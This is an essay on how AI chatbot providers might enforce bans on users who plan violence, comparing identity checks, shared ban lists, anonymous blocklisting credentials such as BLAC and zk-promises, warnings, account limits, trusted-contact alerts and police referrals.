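Some people have no passport or driving licence, and others have one that the provider will not accept. OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries and refuses expired ones, temporary paper licences and scans. People with valid documents can also fail the check. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer in a one-person business describes using a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked, so the developer could not try again with a passport that had the name in English. This is one person's account, but this kind of mistake is likely at a company with customers all over the world.

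NIST encourages services to offer trusted referees for such cases. These are trained staff who have the authority to make a decision when an applicant lacks the usual documents or has recently changed their name. Another person can also vouch for the applicant, which may help someone who is homeless. OpenAI is much harsher and refuses to override a result manually, although people who fail keep their existing access. A provider that required identification from everyone would need referees far more, because a failed check would shut the person out altogether.

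Genuine users in some groups may fail identity checks more often than those in others. NIST requires services to test face-matching software by sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and allows the error rate for any group to be up to 25% higher than the overall rate. For example, if the software rejects 0.6% of genuine users overall, it may reject no more than 0.75% of genuine users in any one group.

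#### Forged documents and stolen images

The same guidelines let document-checking software accept up to 10% of forgeries, but a forger also has to pass the other checks, including a comparison of personal details with official or otherwise credible records. Face-matching software is allowed to wrongly match no more than one in 10,000 pairs of different people, although someone who resembles the person on the passport, such as a sister, is much more likely to pass than a stranger. NIST warns that people can also feed AI-generated video into remote checks, and that the available defences do not stop every such attack. These weaknesses matter most for determined users, whom the checks are supposed to stop.

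Honest users also take on a risk, because thieves can steal the images they submit. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that a breach at an outside customer-service company may have exposed photographs of government IDs that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. Limiting checks to people who appeal reduces the number of images at risk but does not make those images safe. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes a security problem at Persona, in which about 2,500 of its files were accessible on a government-authorised system. There is no evidence that those files included identity images.

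A provider could enforce bans without keeping passport photographs by deleting the images after each check and storing a coded version of the document number, which would let it recognise the same document later. It would have to store this code for every current user, because it can't know in advance whom it will ban, but it could delete the code when a user who was never banned leaves. It would also need an explicit rule for keeping banned users' data, because NIST encourages services to delete face data on request and banned users would have a reason to request it.

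#### Private questions

People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts, sexuality and violent partners, partly because they don't have to give a name. Even if a provider never links a conversation to an identity document, users have to trust that it won't, and that no thief or government will. Some will decide not to ask, probably most often those with the most to fear. 华尔街见闻 quotes one user who responded to ChatGPT's request for identification by suggesting switching to a model that runs on one's own computer. Such comments show that people dislike the checks, but not how many would leave or stop asking.

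Whether identity checks deter legitimate users depends on where the provider requires them. Requiring identification for every account would probably sometimes deter a teenager from asking about depression, but requiring it only from scientists who want to use an advanced biology tool is unlikely to.

### What a perfect check misses

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but not who uses it later. A banned person can borrow a relative's account, steal one, or buy access from a reseller. Providers could repeat the face comparison from time to time, which would make borrowed accounts less convenient but would also inconvenience other users and expose more images to theft. Lending would still be hard to prevent if the account's owner were willing to repeat the comparison. NIST requires services to notify people after a successful identity check and to explain what to do if someone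 else completed it. This helps people whose passports were stolen, but it does not prevent owners from willingly lending their accounts.

The more serious gap is that banned users can switch to another model. Someone banned from ChatGPT can try Claude, Gemini or a smaller company's chatbot that has no identity checks. They can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the numbers that make it work, and run it on their own computer. This requires no account, so no provider can ban them.

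Better checks could even increase displacement, because people who can't return have more reason to go elsewhere. In an earlier invented example, half of the banned people returned at half their former activity and 20% continued at full activity on another service, so the ban removed 55% of the harm. Suppose an identity check cuts the share who return to 5%, but the share who move elsewhere doubles to 40%. The ban then removes:

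1 − (0.05 × 0.5) − (0.40 × 1) = 57.5%

The provider would see returns by banned users fall by 90% and could reasonably consider the check a great success, but the share of harm removed would rise by only 2.5 percentage points. The gain would be larger if fewer people moved elsewhere. Nobody has measured how many banned AI users do so, but the Swiss gamblers who crossed the border suggest that the number could be high.

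How much it helps these users to switch to a local model, which runs on their own computer, depends on what they want to do. 虎嗅网 describes local models as a step down in ability, which matters much more to someone trying to find an unknown flaw in well-defended software than to someone writing threats or fake dating profiles. Identity checks should therefore prevent more harm when they protect capabilities that free models lack. Once someone switches to a local model, there is also no company that could notice a violent conversation and make a referral.

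### Lists shared among companies

If banned people move between providers, the providers could tell one another whom they have banned. Technology companies already share information about child sexual exploitation through Lantern, a programme launched in 2023 by the Tech Coalition, an industry group. When a company finds such abuse, it can upload a "signal", such as a web address, an account detail or a hash (a digital fingerprint of an image or other file). Other members can then look for that signal on their own services.

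Despite its purpose, Lantern mostly contains information about material rather than people. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, the programme had 31 member companies at the end of 2025, and they shared 983,602 signals that year, of which only 6,941 (0.7%) were pieces of account information. Nearly all the rest were web addresses and hashes. These are easier to share because a match shows directly that the same material has appeared again, whereas a matching username or email address shows only that the same person may have an account.

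Lantern has nonetheless helped find banned users. Meta investigated a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing sexual images, and shared related usernames and web addresses through Lantern. Roblox used them to find other accounts belonging to someone it had banned for child exploitation content. Its own systems had apparently not connected those accounts to the ban.

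Lantern's overall effectiveness is hard to judge. Members reported acting against at least 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern signals. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gives a figure of 102,082 for the year before. Members report results voluntarily and have changed how they count them, so this 69% fall does not prove that Lantern became less useful. But the Tech Coalition acknowledges that members shared less account information than before and that some signals were too old to be useful. When people keep opening new accounts, a list goes out of date quickly unless it contains something they can't easily change, such as a verified identity.

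#### How one mistake could spread

A more durable list would also do more harm to anyone on it by mistake. Suppose ten AI providers each wrongly ban one in 10,000 users, a different group at each company, and everybody uses all ten. Without sharing, about one person in 1,000 is wrongly banned from one service but can still use the other nine. If all ten companies automatically enforce one another's bans, the number of people wrongly banned stays the same, but each of them loses access to all ten services.

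Lantern guards against this by requiring a company that receives a signal to investigate it, and to act only if it finds a violation of its own rules. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effect on human rights before its launch, warned that this safeguard could weaken under legal pressure. A company that fears a lawsuit for ignoring a signal may start acting on every signal without investigating. The suits against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge would give AI providers reason to fear such lawsuits.

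The safeguard is also harder to apply to bans over planned violence. If OpenAI tells Anthropic about a user it has just banned, the user may not have written anything alarming to Claude yet, in which case Anthropic would find no violation on its own service. Anthropic could watch the account more closely, which might be enough, or ask OpenAI for the evidence, which would mean passing private conversations between companies. Providers would also disagree about who belongs on the list more often than they would with child sexual abuse material, which is illegal almost everywhere and often recognisable from a single file, because it takes judgement to decide whether a conversation about guns is a plan or a short story.

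Lantern's members promise not to accept material directly from governments, to resist official attempts to gain access, and to disclose any such attempt within 14 days, according to BSR. But the police, and governments that call their critics violent, would want a list of people suspected of planning violence far more than they want Lantern's data.

People would also need to know that they were on the list. Under NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, companies that exchange fraud records across commercial platforms must make users aware of the privacy implications. But a general warning in a privacy policy would be of little use to someone whom five companies had turned away without explaining why.

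When a company shares a mistaken ban, every other company that acted on it needs to correct it too. In Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, and removing it does not by itself reopen accounts that other companies have closed. Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information, but many of these removals were probably routine rather than corrections of errors, because the programme limits how long members may keep data. OpenAI took 11 days to restore the account of the security researcher it had wrongly banned for "Cyber Abuse". If it had shared that ban, every company that acted on it would also have had to learn of the reversal and restore his account.

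## Credentials that block a returning user without revealing a name

Identity checks require every customer to give a name so that a service can recognise the few who are banned. Cryptographers have tried to avoid this with anonymous credentials, which digitally prove that the holder meets a condition, such as not being banned, without revealing who the holder is.

These credentials must let a service refuse a person it has banned without learning who that person is. They must also let it admit everyone else without being able to tell which visits came from the same user. An ordinary username hides the user's name but doesn't meet the second requirement, because the service can see everything done under it, and a single mention of an employer or a street can reveal who did all of it.

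### Nymble: two managers and a daily limit

Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2011) designed the Nymble system for users of Tor, a network that hides people's IP addresses by passing their traffic through several computers. Websites such as Wikipedia could not tell one Tor user from another, so they blocked them all to stop a few vandals.

Nymble splits information about a user between two organisations. The pseudonym manager receives the user's network address and returns a code, which stays the same for that address all day. The nymble manager receives the code and the name of the website, but not the address, and issues 288 tickets for that website, one for every five minutes of the day. The website receives only the tickets, which look random. Neither manager alone can tell which address visited which website, but the two could find out by working together.

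A hidden chain of secret numbers, called seeds, connects each user's tickets. The nymble manager starts with one seed and applies a one-way function to get the next, and so on through the day. A second function turns each seed into the code on a ticket. One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

Suppose a user defaces a page at 10:00 and a moderator notices at 15:00. The website sends the 10:00 ticket to the nymble manager and receives the user's seed for 15:00. It can then compute the codes on all his tickets from then until midnight and refuse them, but it can't work backwards to link his earlier visits. His software checks the website's blacklist before showing a ticket and disconnects if he is on it.

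The system's server needed less than a millisecond to check a ticket against a list of 500, and the whole process took a user about two seconds over the internet.

A ban in this form of Nymble ends at midnight, so it is useless against someone planning an attack. Bans are this short because network addresses change hands, and a longer ban would soon fall on someone else. A longer ban would require tying the tickets to something more lasting than an address. The extra tickets would need little storage, since a day's tickets take up 59 kilobytes and a year's supply for one website would take up about 22 megabytes. Users also have to trust the managers, because a dishonest one could give a banned user a new identity or give an innocent user a banned user's identity.

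### BLAC: proving that a ticket is not yours

*BLAC* (Tsang, Au and colleagues, 2010) removed the need to trust anyone with the power to identify users. An organisation still has to enrol people and make sure nobody enrols twice, but it can't recognise them afterwards, even if it works with the service.

Take a user called Peter. When he enrols, his device chooses a secret number, and the organisation signs it without seeing it. On each visit to a service, his device makes a ticket consisting of a serial number *s* and a tag *t*:

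t = H(s ‖ sid)^x

- *s* is a random serial number, new for every visit.
- *sid* identifies the service, and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end.
- *H* is a hash function, which turns the joined text into a number that looks random.
- *x* is Peter's secret number, used as an exponent.

The arithmetic uses a system in which raising a number to a power is easy but working out the power from the result is practically impossible. A toy version keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose Peter's secret is 3 and the hash on his first visit is 4. Then 4³ is 64, and his tag is the remainder, 18. If the hash on his second visit is 9, his tag is 16. Anyone could find a secret this small by trying every possibility, but the numbers used in practice are hundreds of digits long, so nobody could tell that the two tags came from one person.

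Peter makes threats on his first visit. The service's staff read the conversation a day later and add its ticket to their blacklist without knowing who he is. When he comes back, the service sends his device the list. The device raises 4 to the power of 3 and gets 18 again, which shows that the ticket is his, so it disconnects. The service learns only that somebody on the list tried to return.

Peter could alter his software so that it doesn't disconnect, but he would then have to supply a zero-knowledge proof. This is a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. His proof would have to show that the organisation signed his secret, that he made his new ticket with the same secret, and that none of the listed tickets came from it. For the last part, his device divides the tag his secret would produce by the listed tag, and raises the result to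 a random power *r*:

(H(s ‖ sid)^x ÷ t)^r

Here *s* and *t* come from the listed ticket. For Peter, 18 ÷ 18 is 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so the service refuses him. For a woman whose secret is 5, 4⁵ leaves a remainder of 12. Dividing 12 by 18 gives 16 in this arithmetic, because 16 × 18 also leaves a remainder of 12. If her random power is 2, the result is 3. Any result except 1 clears her, and the random power keeps the service from learning anything more. The rest of the proof shows that she did not make the result up.

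The device has to repeat this for every ticket on the list, so the work grows in proportion to the list's length. On a desktop computer of the time, the server took 0.06 seconds with an empty list and 0.46 seconds with 400 entries, or about a millisecond more per entry. The user's device took 0.73 seconds with 400 entries. At those rates, a list of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in half a year would take the server about three hours per visit and require each user to exchange about three gigabytes of data with it. A list of 1,000 people banned for planning violence would take the server about a second. BLAC is therefore too slow for all of a large provider's bans but could handle the most serious ones.

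### Faster schemes and the cost of lifting a ban

PEREA, a later system by some of the same researchers, reduces this work by checking only a user's most recent tickets, so the length of the list matters much less. But a ban then works only if the service lists the bad visit before the user has made a certain number of further visits, which a fraudster could make in an afternoon. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) keeps the full list but makes the server's work grow logarithmically, so doubling the list adds only a fixed amount of work.

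In *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the user's device holds the account record, including whether the user is banned, and cryptography prevents the user from editing it. On each visit, the service receives a callback, which it can use once to change that record later. To ban someone, the service posts the callback from the visit in which the person misbehaved on a public board. Before the next visit, the user must prove that the device has checked the board recently, for example within the past 24 hours, and applied any of the user's callbacks posted there.

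The server needs 2.8 milliseconds to check a proof, however many people it has banned. One desktop computer handled 268 requests a second, so about 43 could handle a billion visits spread evenly over a day. The user's device does more work, taking up to about 0.6 seconds for each recent visit it has to check. Someone who starts 50 conversations a day would therefore need up to half a minute of computing, or less if the device checks visits in batches. With a 24-hour rule, a banned user might keep access for most of a day, which is a long time if the danger is imminent. The service could require more frequent checks, but that would mean more computing for everyone.

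Services also need to reverse mistakes, and some schemes are surprisingly inefficient at this. *ShadowBlock* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several schemes using a list that began with 1,024 entries. ALPACA, a competing scheme, lifts a ban by adding a note that the ban no longer applies, and never deletes the original entry.

| Scheme | Other users' wait after a ban is lifted | Wait for the person whose ban is lifted |
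|---|---|---|
| BLAC | About 1 second | About 1 second |
| SNARKBlock | 0.54 seconds | 0.54 seconds |
| ALPACA | None | 7.4 to 17.5 seconds |
| ShadowBlock | 0.30 to 0.35 seconds | 0.30 to 0.35 seconds |

The researchers designed the winning scheme themselves, and a list of about a thousand entries is short. A 17.5-second wait is also trivial for someone who has just got an account back. ALPACA's permanent record is more troubling because it keeps every mistaken ban on file.

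### One credential per person

All these schemes fail if a banned person can enrol again. Peter's second credential would contain a new secret, and no ticket on the list would match it. BLAC assumes that each person gets only one credential, and Tsang and colleagues say that they do not solve this problem.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person and nothing more. Each issuer, such as a government, must give each person at most one credential, perhaps by checking passports or tax numbers. At each service, the holder must have a separate pseudonym that the issuer and other services cannot link to anything else, even if they cooperate.

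Under this proposal, a person who signs up twice with the same credential gets the same pseudonym, which the service can ban. Unlike BLAC, the proposal lets the service link a user's visits. That is worse for privacy, but it may suit a chatbot better. Users want to find their old conversations, and a provider that could not link visits would not notice that someone asked about rifles on Monday and a school's timetable on Tuesday.

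Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one controls who can go online. A person could then hold several credentials, and if a provider accepted five issuers, a banned user could come back four times. The proposal aims to stop large-scale deception, and this limit would still severely hamper fraud rings, but a lone attacker needs to return only once. To keep lone attackers out, a provider would have to accept very few issuers or have the issuers check for duplicates among themselves. Either would weaken the protection that multiple issuers are meant to provide.

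### What is in use

Most systems in use prove age, personhood or possession of a genuine device, and few could enforce a ban. A 2024 European Union law requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet can prove that someone is over 18 without giving a name, but, like ChatGPT's age check, this proof doesn't help enforce a ban, which would need a pseudonym that the holder can't replace.

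Apple and the internet company Cloudflare use anonymous tokens based on a standard called Privacy Pass. An issuer checks a device and gives it tokens that websites accept but can't trace. Limiting the number of tokens slows bulk abuse, but it doesn't let a website exclude a particular person, because nobody can connect a used token to its owner. Tsang and colleagues discuss an older design in which the service gives the user a new token at the end of each visit unless they misbehaved. That works only if the service notices the misbehavior before the visit ends, but reviewers often read a conversation much later.

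World ID, which enrols people by scanning their irises, comes closer. Its original protocol gives an app the same code each time a person repeats an action there, so the app can refuse the codes of people it has banned. Adler and colleagues report that the project announced in July 2024 that it had 6 million sign-ups, and they mention a similar credential from the government of British Columbia. There is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic uses an anonymous credential to enforce bans.

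### Lent credentials and lost devices

A banned person can borrow or buy someone else's credential. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire or asking holders to renew their verification from time to time, and limiting how many accounts each credential can open so that it is worth less to a buyer. A ban on the borrower also shuts out the lender, which should discourage people from selling to strangers, but a brother who doesn't know why the first account was closed might still lend his.

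A banned person could get a clean record by claiming to have lost the phone that holds their credential, because a replacement credential in BLAC has a new secret. The organisation can't carry the old bans over because it never knew the old secret, which would have let it recognise all the user's visits. Tsang and colleagues propose that anyone who reports a loss should first get a credential whose visits the service can link for a certain period, which would be longer after repeated losses. People who really lost their phones would have less privacy during that period, and a banned user who accepted the temporary credential would still get back in.

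### Issuers and people who cannot enrol

An issuer that can't track people's activity can still refuse to enrol them. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics, and a dishonest issuer could create extra ones for itself. *Personhood credentials*, by Adler and colleagues, recommends outside audits and a choice of issuers. Commercial ties also matter. Sam Altman co-founded both OpenAI and Tools for Humanity, the company that led World ID's early development. Three of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, although the paper says it does not endorse World ID. If OpenAI accepted only World ID, two companies with the same co-founder would decide who could use ChatGPT.

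About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. Their paper suggests that services could require credentials only for extra features. This is fair to people without documents, but a banned person could still use the basic service without a credential. A provider could reduce the risk by giving users without credentials fewer messages or a less capable model, though that might not hinder someone who only wants to discuss an attack.

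### Wrongful bans

People banned by mistake can often open another account today, but effective credentials would keep them out along with the guilty. Tsang and colleagues' scheme lets a service remove tickets from its blocklist after a week or a month, depending on the offence, or refuse only users who have several tickets on the list. Suppose reviewers wrongly list the ticket from one visit in 10,000. Someone who makes 1,000 visits has a 9.5% chance of a wrongful ban if one ticket is enough, and about 0.5% if it takes two. A second chance is reasonable for rude language but not for a credible plan to kill someone, so a provider would need separate lists for minor and serious offences.

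BLAC could make appeals fairer. Peter's device can identify his ticket on the list, so he knows which visit led to the ban. He can also prove that the ticket is his without giving his name, and ask the service to review that conversation. The ChatGPT subscriber whom OpenAI accused of a link to a closed account apparently had no such information to respond to.

Providers could use a version of BLAC to share bans without sharing names. Leaving *sid* out of the formula lets one service add another's tickets to its own list. This would reduce displacement, but a wrongful ban would also follow a person to other providers. A refusal can also reveal which other services a person has used. If Wikipedia listed only tickets from YouTube, it would know that anyone it turned away had used YouTube.

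### When the police need a name

Anonymous credentials conflict most directly with referring users to the police. A provider that finds a credible plan for an attack can block the user, but it can't get a name from the credential. Older designs included an authority that could unmask users. Tsang and colleagues rejected such designs because users could never be sure the authority would use its power fairly. An AI provider might still prefer one if unmasking required, for example, a court order and the cooperation of two independent bodies.

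Even without a name, the police may be able to identify someone from payment records, network addresses or the conversation itself. Adler and colleagues warn that the credentials they describe do not prevent such tracking. But the more a provider does to keep this information from identifying its users, the less it can tell the police.

BLAC would also hide which banned user had tried to return. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker had needed such a credential for both of her accounts, OpenAI could have kept her off the second one. But it would have learned only that a banned user had tried to return, not that it was the user whose messages about gun violence its staff had discussed reporting.

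## Responses other than closing the account

An AI provider can do other things about a worrying user besides banning them. It can send a warning, limit what the account can do, offer help, or make a referral to someone who can act in the world. These responses suit different people and need different information:

| Response | Users it could influence | What the provider must observe | What it must store |
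|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | People who act on impulse or don't know the rule | A single message that breaks a rule | The date of the warning and the reason for it |
| Limits on the account | People who want practical help from the model | Warning signs, often across several conversations | A record of those signs for as long as the limits last |
| Offer of help | People in distress who want things to change | Signs of distress | Nothing for a helpline number; a friend's or relative's contact details for an alert |
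| Referral | People whom police, doctors or parents can find and influence | Enough of the conversation for a person to judge the danger | The conversations and anything that identifies the user |

### Warnings and explanations

Good evidence on warnings comes from a field experiment on Twitter, which Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues report in *Short of Suspension*. They found 4,327 followers of 27 users whom Twitter had suspended in the summer of 2020. All of these followers had used hateful terms in at least 3% of their own tweets. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or one of six warning groups. Each person in the warning groups received a public tweet saying that Twitter had suspended someone they followed and that they could lose their account too. The six versions varied in how much they stressed what a suspended user would lose, the credibility of the threat or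 the legitimacy of the sender.

In the following week, the hateful share of the warned users' tweets fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, a reduction of about a tenth. The average participant posted about eight tweets a day, so this amounts to roughly 0.4 fewer hateful tweets per person over the week. The researchers found no effect over four weeks. One of the 27 suspended users accounted for 1,889 of the followers, so the result may depend heavily on a single community.

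The warnings came from unknown accounts with about 100 followers each. A warning from Twitter might have been more effective, or it might have made people angry, although the experiment showed no sign of a backlash. The messages that stressed what users would lose along with their account seemed to work least well, but the differences between versions were small. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have made people think about their language without frightening them. This fits Twitter's own test of a prompt that appeared before users sent an offensive reply, in which 34% of those who saw the prompt reviewed their reply or did not send it.

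An AI provider could easily send similar warnings, but the results would be harder to interpret. Hateful tweets are harmful in themselves, so a drop in their number is an improvement. After a warning, a man may stop telling a chatbot about an attack but keep planning it, and the provider then loses the evidence it would need for a referral.

Removing posts may do little to change how the people who write them behave. In another field experiment on Twitter, a researcher reported randomly chosen hateful posts, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. The reports had no detectable effect on whether the users posted hate again. A clear explanation might work better, because people can avoid a penalty only if they know what would cause it. It would be most useful to someone who broke a rule by mistake. But someone threatening his former girlfriend already knows what he is doing, and a precise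 explanation could teach him which words to avoid.

### Limits on what the account can do

OpenAI announced several new limits on 30 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence or seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. These measures cover adults as well as teenagers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a milder step, in which ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that a user could misuse when the user's recent chats show warning signs of violence.

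To apply such limits, a provider has to keep information about a user across chats. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a message may seem harmless on its own but be part of a worrying pattern across conversations. If the user opens a second account, the provider has to detect that pattern from scratch. Limits on an account therefore have the same weakness as a ban, although someone who can still use most of ChatGPT has less reason to open another account.

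Users can't get around a limit by changing accounts if it applies to everyone. For example, ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. This also restricts historians, journalists and others with good reasons to ask, and Constantin notes that the limits apply even when the details are available elsewhere online.

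Pausing an account gives an impulsive user time to calm down but, like waiting periods for gun buyers, may do less to prevent violence against others than to prevent suicide. A user who waits for the pause to end returns to an account whose history the provider already has, which is an advantage over a ban.

The provider also has to decide whether to tell users about limits on their accounts. A dangerous user who learns of them may leave for another service. If the provider keeps the limits secret, many harmless people will get worse answers without knowing why or being able to appeal.

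### Keeping a dangerous user's account open

Some people would argue that a provider should restrict a dangerous user's account instead of closing it. After a ban, the provider can no longer see what the person is doing, at least until it recognises a new account, and the ban may push them to a service with weaker safeguards. Yildirim and colleagues studied warnings partly because bans may send people to more radical sites without reducing the total amount of hate online.

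Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users have written worrying messages that do not justify calling the police, and that five of them will later write something that does. If the provider bans all 100 and half come back, it can expect to see later messages from two or three of the five. Those messages will probably come from accounts it has not linked to the old ones, so reviewers will not have the earlier conversations. If the provider restricts the accounts instead and 80 users stay, it can expect to see later messages from four of the five, with their full history. The drawback is that it continues to serve 80 of these users rather than 50.

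Restricting an account instead of closing it may still help someone carry out an attack. A restricted chatbot can refuse to discuss weapons but still help a user find out when a school day ends or write a farewell letter, because many other people ask for the same things. Long conversations about a grievance might calm the user or deepen the obsession, and the provider cannot be sure in advance which.

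Observation also helps only if someone reads the conversations in time. The summary of the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. If reviewers are weeks behind, the user keeps full use of the model while the public gains nothing from the observation.

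Even timely observation is a form of surveillance. In the example, 95 of the 100 people never write anything that would justify a referral, but reviewers keep reading their conversations. A ban would take away those people's accounts but intrude less on their privacy. The problem would be worse if the police asked a provider to keep an account open so they could learn more. The company would then be watching someone on behalf of the state, possibly without the court order the police would need to do it themselves.

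Companies also have to consider lawsuits. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer harm and wrongful death suits (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). A provider that recorded its concerns about a user and kept serving him would give plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger. But a ban is not a reliable legal defence. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and the victims' families still sued the company for not telling anyone.

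These objections are hard to answer if the provider plans to watch someone indefinitely, but much weaker if it keeps the account open for only a few days while a particular reviewer decides whether to make a referral.

### Offers of help

Bans and limits do not address a user's reasons for wanting to do harm. British gambling services have tried to address both motive and opportunity through a programme called TalkBanStop. It combines a helpline run by the charity GamCare, Gamban software that blocks gambling sites on a person's own devices, and Gamstop, which excludes the person from licensed sites.

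In an evaluation by TalkBanStop (2026), 68% of participants said that using more than one part of the programme made it "much easier" to reduce their gambling, and another 20% said it made this a bit easier. 54% strongly agreed that combining tools with support had changed their behaviour. These results are self-reported and come from a one-hour online session with 55 people (68% is about 37 people), with no comparison group. The organisers recruited participants through GamCare and Gamban, so the sample overrepresented people who had installed the software and probably missed those who gave up early.

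According to the programme's records, gambling helpline advisers issued 12,197 links to free blocking software in the year to spring 2025. These led to only 6,426 sign-ups (53%), even though the recipients had contacted the helpline. If an AI provider showed a helpline number to people who had not asked for help, a much smaller share would probably use it.

An earlier survey suggests why barriers and help might work better together. *Gamban's Impact* (Kallman and Wyllie, 2020) found that thinking about the barrier was often enough to make an urge to gamble fade, but people who remained isolated, in poor health or in serious debt tended to keep gambling. Gamban paid for the research, though it did not control the content, and only 280 of about 12,000 users replied. Likewise, someone may hold a grievance against a former employer long after losing a ChatGPT account.

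ChatGPT already directs people in distress to local crisis services. In May 2026 OpenAI began to add a way of involving someone they know, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It works as follows:

1. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
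3. Trained staff review the situation, and OpenAI tries to complete this review within an hour.
4. If the staff agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message contains no details or transcripts of the chats.

Alerting a ChatGPT user's trusted contact reveals far less than a police referral, and the user agrees to it in advance. People set it up when they want protection, as they do with gambling self-exclusion schemes such as Gamstop. But Gamstop users must stay excluded for a set period, while ChatGPT users can remove the contact at any time.

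The feature covers only self-harm. Extending it to violence against others would be difficult because the contact might be the intended victim. An alert could warn a wife that her husband was dangerous, but it could also put her in more danger if he had read that OpenAI might contact her. Still, self-harm alerts could cover some users who are a danger to others, because some attackers also intend to die. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed herself, although the public does not know whether she discussed suicide with ChatGPT.

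*ChatGPT Adds ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature to Send Alerts When Conversations Get Dangerous* repeats OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that 0.15% of weekly users expressed a risk of self-harm or suicide. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people a week. Reviewers will see only those who have nominated a contact and whose risk appears serious, but even a small fraction of 1.2 million would be a lot of cases to review each within an hour.

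### Referral to someone who can act

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including these numbers.

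OpenAI reports child sexual exploitation far more often than it refers users to the police for violence, partly because exploitation material is much easier to recognise than a plan for violence. Its *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, over 300 times the rate of police referrals for violence. In the same six months, governments sent OpenAI only 28 emergency requests for user data. The police will therefore seldom learn about a dangerous conversation by asking for it, so much depends on whether the provider decides to tell them.

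Threat assessment means judging whether someone is moving towards violence. Assessors distinguish between making a threat and posing one, because many people who make threats never act on them and some attackers never threaten anyone. They therefore look beyond a person's words to factors such as access to weapons, recent losses and behaviour towards the possible victim. A chat log may mention all of these, but the provider usually can't check whether any of it is true.

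The police can check on a possible victim, gather evidence and arrest the user, as a case in Florida shows. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. Officers visited the woman to check that she was safe. She told them he had been harassing her by phone and on social media, and she had kept screenshots. The police then arrested him. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking and making written death threats, and received eight years' probation.

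He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun. His lawyer later said he owned no guns, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). OpenAI could not have determined from the messages whether he did. It also did not know about the screenshots, which provided evidence beyond the conversation itself.

The man wrote that he would kill the woman by the end of the month. 박's account places his plans in March, so if he wrote the message then, his deadline passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the records. Neither report says when OpenAI first flagged the account or when it contacted the FBI, so the delay could have occurred at either organisation. Two months of messages made it easier to show that he was rehearsing a plan and not just venting, but the woman was in danger while he was sending them.

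A second case shows how a referral can harm someone whose guilt is in dispute. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accuse of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved the boy's life if the farmer is guilty, but if he is innocent, it led to his wrongful detention and separation from his son.

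The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators what the farmer typed but not ChatGPT's replies. The records in the Florida case left out the replies too. Investigators need them to judge a user fairly, because a violent sentence means something different if it continues a story that the chatbot began. The replies could also show whether the chatbot encouraged the user or urged him to get help. OpenAI may leave them out to limit what it discloses, but they might also contain evidence against the company.

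OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. As evidence, it links to news reports on two cases, in Brazil and Florida, which it chose from more than 200. At the third quarter's rate, it would refer over 800 people a year. If 10% of those referrals were mistaken, police would wrongly investigate at least 80 people a year. Nobody outside the company can tell, even roughly, what the true share is.

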